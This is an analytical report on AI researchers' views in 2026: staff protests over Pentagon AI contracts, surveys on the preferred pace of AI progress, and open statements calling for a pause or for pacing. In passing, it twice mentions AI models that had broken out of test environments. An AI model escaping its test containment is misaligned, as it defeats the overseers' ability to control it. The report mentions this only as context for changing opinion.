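Researchers at rival companies reacted before the deadline passed. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on 27 February that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their employers to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The number of signatories soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according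 to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and later approached a thousand. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models.

When Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting it within hours. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that they signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The brief opposes punishing a supplier for refusing terms, so a researcher who is happy to build weapons could still sign it. The open letter is better evidence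 of views on military uses, and even its signatories did not ask their employers to stop working for the Pentagon.

Nobody knows how many colleagues read the letter and decided not to sign. But the letter fits the GovAI results, in which researchers objected far more to autonomous weapons than to the military itself.

### What the protests achieved

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

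Google followed in the spring and allowed the military to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". When news of the deal leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing it, and the number later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the result shameful because Google had no veto over how the military used the model and had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request. The contract includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this imposes no enforceable obligation.

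This time Google's management did not give way, and told staff that the company "proudly" works with the US military. A former employee who resigned over Maven said staff had lost influence since 2018 because layoffs had made them easier to replace, companies hoped AI might replace engineers altogether, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that people once used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. There may therefore have been fewer signatures in 2026 than in 2018 because protest had become harder and less likely to succeed, rather than because researchers had come to accept military work.

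### The state of the case

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government acted under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one set of measures. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the Pentagon may drop Claude because it dislikes Anthropic's restrictions, but may not punish the company by ordering other agencies to cut ties with it or telling contractors not to do unrelated business with it.

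On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

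The outcome matters to researchers who object only to particular uses. If the government can blacklist a supplier for insisting on limits, a company that wants to sell to the military may have to either accept every lawful use or lose much more than one contract.

### The case for defence work

Many people in the field think it is good to help their country's armed forces. In the Georgetown survey, respondents spoke of protecting their fellow citizens and of "preventing bad things from happening". Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has argued that a society which asks people to risk their lives owes them what they need to do the job. Palantir has a financial interest in this view, but many people without defence contracts also hold it. It is a strong reply to people who refuse to do any work for a democratic country's army, since most of them still expect the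 army to defend them. The argument is less effective against objections to a particular weapon, because a country can equip its soldiers well without letting machines decide whom to kill.

Supporters also point to what military money has paid for. One Georgetown respondent named the internet and GPS, and others valued funding for research with no immediate commercial use. This answers the objection about funds well when researchers can publish their results and everyone benefits, but less well for applied projects or when a grant steers a laboratory towards problems that interest the military.

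Another argument for defence work is that people who take part can influence how the military uses AI. In 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave this as one reason for bidding on a large Pentagon cloud computing contract, along with support for those who defend the country. Some employees objected, but Microsoft stayed in the competition and won the contract the following year. Just under half of the Georgetown respondents who answered the question called the chance to influence the department a compelling benefit. Those who already viewed defence work positively chose it more often, so the argument seems to appeal less to people who would need persuading. Bengio, who opposes military uses of AI, has said that military organisations "put duty before morality", which would leave a well-meaning engineer little room to change anything.

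Events in 2026 offer some evidence on both sides. Anthropic, already a supplier, lost its government contracts after it tried to keep two limits. OpenAI may have done a little better. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's lacked. But OpenAI had published only part of the text, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

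Refusing military work doesn't necessarily stop it. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis that Google gave up in 2018, and OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic within hours. Supporters of military work can reasonably say that if somebody is going to do it, it should be people who worry about it. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" instead wanted all the companies to refuse the same terms together, so that the Pentagon could not play one off against another. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms of the kind Anthropic rejected.

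## Whether progress should be slower or faster: the survey answers

At least four surveys since 2023 have covered AI researchers' views on the pace of AI, and no two used the same question. The wording matters because someone can want the whole field to slow down but oppose one company slowing down alone, since a competitor may do the work instead. A survey question therefore has to specify who would slow down and what "slower" is compared with.

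### What "slower" can mean

A person's preferred pace is the speed of AI progress they think would be best, compared with the present speed. Suppose the field now advances by 100 units a year, and could advance by 150 if everyone worked as fast as possible and skipped safety tests. Someone who wants progress to be slower than now prefers a speed below 100, while someone who only objects to going as fast as possible prefers a speed below 150 and may still want the field to speed up, for example to 120.

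A pause halts some kind of work until a set date or until developers meet a condition, such as showing that they can control a system, while a stop halts it with no plan to restart. Pauses are hard to place on a scale from slower to faster. If the whole field paused for six months and then went back to 100 units a year, it would advance 450 units in five years instead of 500, which is only 10% slower. If it resumed at 115 units a year, it would end up slightly ahead of where it would have been without the pause.

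Suppose a researcher is content with the present speed of AI progress. Asked whether it should be slower or faster, she chooses the current speed. She disagrees that AI should advance as quickly as possible, because she thinks companies could go faster by skipping safety tests and that they shouldn't. She agrees that developers should pause a project if its model fails a test, until they have fixed the problem, but she disagrees with stopping AI research altogether. Four newspapers that each had one of these answers could accurately describe her as satisfied with the pace, critical of fast development, in favour of a pause and against a ban.

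Anyone who wants to stop all AI development should also want it to be slower, and anyone who wants it slower should also oppose the maximum speed. The reverse doesn't hold, so a large majority could oppose the maximum speed even if hardly anyone wanted to slow down.

### The 2023 question

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents "what rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". Of those surveyed, 675 people answered. Grace and colleagues published the results in whole percentages, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives them to one decimal place.

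| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

The instruction about all projects removed the worry that a careful company would slow down while a reckless one kept going, so a respondent who strongly opposed one company slowing down alone could still choose "somewhat slower". But a researcher who wanted to slow down the largest language models and speed up medical imaging had to pick one speed for both.

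The question was about what would make people hopeful, not which policies they supported. Someone might feel most hopeful about slower progress and still think that any government attempt to slow it would do more harm than good.

The answer "current speed" is ambiguous. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% the first. If AI progress speeds up without intervention, keeping it at its 2023 speed until 2028 would require deliberately preventing it from accelerating. Some respondents who chose "current speed" may have wanted that, but others probably meant that nobody should interfere, in which case they were accepting faster progress later.

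ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI had appeared that spring, so respondents had already had a chance to think about the subject. Respondents still disagreed about whether progress should be faster or slower, but they disagreed less about how large the change should be. Almost 80% chose the current speed or one step faster or slower.

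In the same survey, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered a question on safety research thought society should give it a higher priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress. AI Impacts chose at random who saw each question, so it is reasonable to combine the two results. They imply that at least 35% of researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority without wanting slower progress.

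### One set of answers, four headlines

To get totals for each side, add the two "slower" answers and the two "faster" answers:

Slower: 4.8 + 29.9 = 34.7%

Faster: 22.8 + 15.6 = 38.4%

Balance: 38.4 − 34.7 = 3.7 percentage points in favour of faster progress

With 675 respondents, the margin of error on that balance is about 6.4 points, so the balance could easily be due to chance. Researchers as a whole may have leaned slightly towards slower progress.

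These totals treat "much" and "somewhat" alike. On a scale from −2 for "much slower" to 2 for "much faster", the average answer is about 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.09. Although "somewhat slower" was the most common answer, the lean towards faster progress is larger than chance would explain, because more than three times as many respondents chose "much faster" as "much slower". This result only holds if "much" counts about twice as much as "somewhat", and respondents weren't asked what they meant by either.

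The people who chose "current speed" make an even bigger difference to the headline, depending on where one puts them.

| What happens to the "current speed" answers | Resulting headline |
|---|---|
| They stay separate | 38% want faster progress and 35% want slower |
| They join the "slower" answers | 62% do not want AI progress to speed up |
| They join the "faster" answers | 65% do not want AI progress to slow down |
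| They drop out | 53% of those who want a change want faster progress |

A campaigner for a slowdown could accurately quote the 62% and a lobbyist for an AI company the 65%, but both figures include the same 27% of respondents, who asked for no change. The fairest summary reports those respondents separately.

The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* reported the slower and faster camps separately, but put both at about 35%, which understates the faster one. It also presented the result as showing that researchers were undecided on whether AI development needs a pause, though the question didn't mention one. Some of those who chose "somewhat slower" might have opposed a pause, and someone who wanted a short pause followed by a return to the usual pace could have chosen almost any of the middle three answers.

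### As quickly as possible

The UCL survey of June and July 2024 asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reports that four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, leaving roughly 31% who did neither. With 4,260 responses, the margin of error is at most 1.5 points, so sampling error does not explain the gap.

About 58% of the UCL respondents who took a side opposed progress as fast as possible, while only 47% of the AI Impacts respondents who wanted a change of speed wanted a slower one. The difference in wording can produce this gap by itself. Wanting the field to slow down is a stronger position than not wanting it to move as fast as possible, so more people should hold the weaker one. The gap therefore doesn't show that researchers turned against fast progress during the eight or nine months between the surveys.

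The difference is smaller than the wording would suggest. Taken literally, "as quickly as possible" means the highest achievable speed, and only the 15.6% who chose "much faster" in 2023 clearly wanted anything like that. If everyone else had read the UCL statement literally, up to 84% might have disagreed with it, but only 40% did.

The most likely explanation is that many people don't read "as quickly as possible" literally. A researcher could agree with the statement to mean that nobody should hold up useful work without a good reason, while being quite happy with the current speed. Survey respondents are also known to tend to agree with the statements they are shown, which would have raised the 29% somewhat. Some of the same people might also have agreed with a statement that AI should be developed more slowly.

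O'Donovan and colleagues also invited a wider range of authors than AI Impacts did. No one has put both questions to the same people, so it is unclear how much of the difference in answers comes from the samples. But the wording alone explains the direction of the difference well enough.

The UCL statement also did not specify who would slow down. A respondent thinking about competition with other countries might have agreed that their own country should develop AI as quickly as possible, while wishing that everybody would take longer. The AI Impacts question was designed to separate those two wishes, but the UCL answers combine them.

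### Halting AGI research until it is controllable

The AAAI survey, published in March 2025, asked whether researchers should halt work aimed at AGI until they have a way to fully control such systems. Of those who answered, 70% opposed this. The other 30% may include people with no opinion, so support was at most 30%.

Participants could skip topics. Even if only 160 of the 475 had answered this question, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so a majority would still have opposed the halt. The larger uncertainty is that people who chose the topic may think differently from those who skipped it.

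The result does not necessarily show that respondents oppose slowing down, because the question proposed a halt with an exceptionally demanding condition. Engineers rarely have full control over any complicated system, so a strict reader could take the condition to mean that AGI research should end for good. A researcher might have rejected this halt but supported a pause until developers had passed a specific set of tests, or wanted the field to move at half its present speed.

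Some researchers may also have opposed the halt for reasons unrelated to how fast AI should progress. Many respondents doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Some of them may have seen little point in halting research towards a goal they considered distant, or thought that researchers must build something closer to AGI before they can learn to control it.

Up to 30% of AAAI respondents may have supported a halt to research aimed at AGI, which is surprisingly high given that fewer than 5% of AI Impacts respondents wanted even "much slower" progress in 2023. But the AAAI question covered only AGI research, so a specialist in planning software or medical imaging could support a halt without expecting their own field to slow down. "Much slower" in the AI Impacts survey applied to every project, including theirs. People seem to find it easier to support a slowdown that affects somebody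 else's work, though these two surveys are too different to show this conclusively.

### The survey reported in November 2026

On 7 November 2026 Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This would be the first survey known to have found a majority of AI researchers in favour of slowing down.

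The only source found for this survey is press coverage. Without the organisers' own report, readers cannot check whom they invited, how many people answered, how they worded the question or what share chose each option. "More than half" could mean 51% or 75%. The result therefore deserves less weight than the other three, even if it fits the mood of 2026.

The phrase "slowing or stopping" also combines two different wishes. If 55% favoured one or the other, those who wanted to stop could be 5% of respondents or 50%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans polled in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Researchers may well feel the same, but the combined figure can't show whether they do, so it isn't evidence that they support a ban.

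Sandle's description of unease about the pace as "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners" would already have been true in 2023. More than a third of AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress that year, far more than the tenth or so with a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. If anything is new in the 2026 survey, it is the size of the group and perhaps the strength of its views.

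### Has opinion changed since 2023?

| Survey | When people answered | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | The best speed for all AI projects over five years, compared with the current speed | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | About 40% against, 29% for |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | Halting AGI research until it can be fully controlled | 70% against |
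| Survey reported by Sandle | Reported November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half for |

The share of researchers who want slower progress appears to have risen from 35% in 2023 to more than 50% in 2026. Random sampling error in the 2023 figure is under 4 points, so it can't explain much of the increase. Differences in question wording and in who took part might explain much of it.

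The 2023 question covered all AI, while the 2026 survey was about frontier AI, which a few large companies build. Someone content with the speed of the whole field could still want those companies to slow down. For this difference in wording to turn the 35% of 2023 into a majority, about 57% of the people who chose "current speed" would have had to favour slowing down when asked only about the frontier, which is a large share but not an implausible one.

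Leaving out the middle option could have nearly the same effect. Excluding the "current speed" answers from the 2023 results raises the "slower" share to 47%, with a margin of error of more than 4 points. If the 2026 respondents had to choose between slowing down and speeding up, a bare majority for slowing down would be consistent with no change of opinion since 2023.

AI Impacts' experiments show that researchers' answers can be sensitive to how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave three versions of a question about human extinction to different random groups. The share who put the chance at 10% or more was 41%, 47% or 51%, depending on the version. One version was limited to the next hundred years and another to a loss of control over AI, but a reader skimming the results would miss these differences. In the same survey, respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people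 by 2047 when asked about all tasks, and by 2116 when asked about all occupations. Attitudes to the pace of development may be steadier than forecasts, but nobody has tested this.

The wording of the questions might also have made the 15-point rise in support smaller than the true rise. The 2023 question told respondents to assume that everyone would slow down together. If the 2026 question did not, some people who would welcome a general slowdown may have declined to endorse one because they feared that rivals would ignore it.

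The effect of the sample is harder to estimate. It may be small when all the respondents come from leading conferences. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. A survey that recruited company staff, or people on a mailing list about AI safety, could get different results.

Who chooses to answer is probably a bigger problem than which conferences they attend. Suppose that in 2026 opinion was unchanged, but people who didn't want a slowdown responded at two thirds of the rate of those who did, a gap about as large as the one AI Impacts found for women in 2023. The apparent share in favour of slowing down would then be

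34.7 ÷ (34.7 + 65.3 × 2/3) = 44%.

That would account for almost two thirds of the gap between 35% and 50%. If the wording had no effect, people who wanted a slowdown would have to respond at nearly twice the rate of everybody else to produce a majority. This is possible if the invitation mentioned catastrophic risk.

Wording and sample could together explain the whole difference between the surveys, but there are still decent reasons to think that many researchers changed their minds. By 2026, they had seen AI models break out of test environments and well-known colleagues resign in protest. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked for tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI research deliberately, though even someone who likes the present speed might want that ability. The general public was uneasy too, with 64% of US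 adults calling AI development "too fast" in October 2026 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Researchers' views on AI policy don't always follow the news, however. In AI Impacts surveys, the share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. It reached only 70% in 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT and a 13-year shift toward earlier dates in the forecast for machines outperforming people at every task. Over the same year, the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. A rise of 15 points or more in three years would therefore be fast compared with earlier surveys, though the events of 2026 were more alarming than the release of ChatGPT.

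The best evidence of a change would come from asking the same kind of people the same question again, which is why AI Impacts keeps its questionnaire almost identical from one round to the next. But the respondents to its 2024 round answered too early to have been influenced by the resignations or the escaped models.

Even an exact repeat would have one weakness, because the speed that respondents use for comparison has changed. A researcher might have chosen "current speed" in 2023 because she liked the rate at which AI was improving then. If progress had doubled in speed by 2026 and she still preferred the old rate, she would now have to answer "slower". The survey would count her as a new supporter of slowing down, although her preferred speed had not changed. To distinguish her from someone who had changed their mind, the question would have to name a fixed point of comparison, such as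 the speed of progress in 2023.

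## Public statements by researchers on pausing or pacing AI

Researchers have also given their views on the pace of AI development by signing public statements. Signatories endorse the same text, usually under their own names, so a statement, unlike an anonymous survey, can show which people were willing to back a specific request in front of their colleagues and employers.

A list of signatures can't show what share of the field agrees, because it leaves out everyone who read the text and declined, and everyone who never saw it. If nobody signs a text they disagree with, then for any group

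share who sign = share who agree × share of those people who sign.

A list of signatories doesn't show how many other people agree with a statement. If 10% of a company's staff sign, the whole staff may agree and one in ten signed, half may agree and one in five of those signed, or only the signatories may agree.

A signature is also weak evidence of what else a person wants. People sign texts they find acceptable, even if they would have preferred much stronger ones, so the signatories of a mild statement can disagree about almost everything else.

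| Statement | Published | What it asks for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if the companies refused |
| Statement on AI risk | May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular |
| Statement on superintelligence | October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Not stated, but in practice governments |
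| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Tools that would make it possible to pace automated AI research | The US government, working with other countries |

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and to use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter said it was not asking for a pause in AI development in general.

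More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. They included leading researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, but also Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many people who do no AI research, so the total does not measure opinion in the field. The organisers did not check every name at first, and LeCun, who disagreed with the letter, had to deny publicly that he had signed it.

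Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major objected that it focused on imaginary superhuman minds while companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and a pause in training bigger models wouldn't have prevented anyone from addressing the harms of existing ones, but those harms do not seem to have been its main concern. Andrew Ng raised the practical objection that nobody could carry out a moratorium unless governments stepped in. No government did, and the companies went on building larger models.

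Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause and asked those who replied why they had signed. Many did not believe that a pause would happen or would achieve much, and relatively few thought AI was about to threaten humanity's existence. They had signed to raise the alarm or to start a debate, so for a good number of them a signature did not indicate support for the pause itself.

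The second statement avoided this problem by making no specific proposal. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, signed the statement, as did Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

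Critics again complained that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, and some found it strange that people would warn about a product they were building. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered the first complaint by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. He had kept the statement short so that people who agreed about the danger could sign it even if they disagreed about the remedy. This worked, but it also means that readers can't infer a signer's policy views from a signature. Bengio and Altman both signed, and three years later Bengio was urging safety-minded staff to leave OpenAI, which Altman runs.

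### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute went much further than a six-month pause. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with a deliberately mixed group of public figures that included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The statement soon had more than 100,000 signatures.

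Very few of the signatories came from the leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in the corporate leadership, and nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only chief executive to sign was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute wrote the statement and grades the companies on safety, so it has an interest in treating a signature as a mark of responsibility, but the count is easy to check against the public list.

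Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently left the White House, called the statement impossible to turn into policy. He was unsure how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it, and he suspected that enforcing the ban would end with governments running the only laboratory allowed to build it. Russell replied that it was hardly a ban, just a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose developers think it might kill everyone. That is a good answer to people who think the request is extreme, but it doesn't address Ball's question of how scientists would reach a consensus.

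### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, drew far more support inside the companies. It says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. It asks the US government to work with other countries on technical tools and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI research.

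Nothing in the text asks anyone to slow down now.

Some of the press misreported what the letter asks for. CNN, in a report carried by the North Carolina television station ABC11, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly noted that the letter asks only for a slowdown to be possible later.

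The statement doesn't describe the tools. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts say companies want neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once, with some way to verify a slowdown. Some experts suggest a deal modelled on nuclear arms control. Research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, might help with verification. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists MIRI's finding that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them. An inspector could then in principle rerun some of the computation a company had declared and check whether the results matched, but this wouldn't detect computation the company hadn't declared.

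### Who signed it

Most of the signatures arrived before the statement was public. Stan reports 1,134 on 28 July, the day the statement came out. A later copy of the website shows 1,171, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after publication, so press reports give slightly different totals. The list grew by only 8% in its first day, and on 30 July *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 1,200". The number of signatures probably depends a good deal on whom the organisers reached before publication.

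Readers can count the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* by employer using a copy of the public list saved on the first evening.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July 2026 | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) appear only as "Anonymous" with the name of their employer. An anonymous signature is weaker evidence than a named one, because the reader has to take the organisers' word that the person exists and works there, and because the signatory risks less by signing. The list doesn't include the anonymous signatories' reasons for withholding their names.

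The people on the list are not all AI researchers, either. Research scientists and engineers make up much of the list, but it also includes a recruiter, account executives and a content producer. The surveys of conference authors would have invited few of those people, and probably not all of the engineers.

The most senior signatories attracted the most attention. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, including Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. The chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman) also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment. Mowshowitz thought xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

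Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic linked it to research it had published in June on AI that improves itself. OpenAI was vaguer about timing, writing that the world might have to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future". Axios reports that Altman told journalists OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, unlike the Google staff who opposed their own management by signing letters about military contracts.

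### Did a tenth of Anthropic's staff sign?

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the signatories at three companies by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each on 28 July. By then the Anthropic count had reached 546:

546 ÷ 5,567 = 9.8%.

The same sum gave 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

LinkedIn is a rough source, since it relies on people to update their own profiles. A better one appeared in the autumn, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that the company had about 5,300 staff on 30 September, which would make the share 10.3%. But that was two months after the statement, and the company was growing fast, from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024. If it had added the same number every month,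 it would have had about 4,900 at the end of July:

546 ÷ 4,900 = 11.1%.

LinkedIn's figure was evidently too high, but about one employee in nine or ten had signed by that evening, whichever denominator is used.

The fraction measures willingness to sign among all employees, including lawyers and sales staff, so it doesn't show how many employees, or how many researchers, agreed with the statement. The nine tenths who didn't sign include people who thought it went too far, people who thought it didn't go far enough, and no doubt some who were away. Mowshowitz believes that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the three companies signed, compared with 4% of all their staff together. This is plausible given the names at the top, but nobody seems to have counted.

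Comparing companies is even riskier. The share of staff who signed is three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, possibly because Anthropic's staff are more worried. They may also have heard about the statement earlier, or felt safer signing after seeing their chief executive's name. Google's figure includes signatories from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, but divides by DeepMind's headcount alone.

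These doubts mostly disappear when nearly everyone signs. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman, whom it had just dismissed. With nine tenths of the staff signing, there could not have been a silent majority on the other side, though some people may have signed because their colleagues had.

The superintelligence statement had 15 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in November 2025. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,054 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on its first day, about 70 times as many. The difference in wording can't explain the whole gap, because the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* recruited inside the companies and the intervening months had been alarming. Still, a gap that large suggests that many employees who would not sign a prohibition were willing to ask for the means to slow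 down.

### A text that many people could sign

The signatories held very different views. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause". But some clearly want something close to one. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, signed but said he opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI after attacking the superintelligence statement, also signed. He said he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

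The list even includes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest six weeks later. He and Amodei had signed the same sentence.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants development to stop, criticized the statement clause by clause as too soft. He objected to its opening, which says that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the shorter commute. He thought security measures and oversight would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves, and that "pace" was a way to avoid writing "stop". He was still glad that the statement existed, and especially that it was so clear about automated research.

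Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the wording. He thinks "stop" would have lost many signatories, and that "pace" distinguished the request from earlier campaigns for a pause. The vague wording let people sign whether they thought development should slow down now, later or possibly never. He is probably right that it attracted more signatories, but it also means the 1,224 signatures support only the minimal request. A politician who cites them in favour of an actual slowdown overstates what the signatories agreed to.

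Readers of his post disagreed about whether the statement would achieve anything. One thought that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, but that this one was aimed at a government that didn't want to share control of an important military technology. He recalled that the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence, even though they had built them. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

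Schulman wrote in his comment that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In September the lawmakers behind three of the strongest state laws on frontier AI went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier companies to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company will not pace itself alone. On his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves the self-improving AI that the statement warned about. Anthropic's endorsement of the statement has therefore committed it to very little, though this isn't exactly hypocrisy, since the statement itself blames competition for making it so hard to slow down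 alone.

### A pledge to stop together

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Similarly, a researcher who stops work on her own may lose her job while the project continues without her.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, tries to remove that risk by making the pledge conditional. Researchers would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months, but only once at least *N* employees of every frontier company had made the same pledge. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to work on anything except safety. The proposal is modelled on synthetic biologists' decision to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

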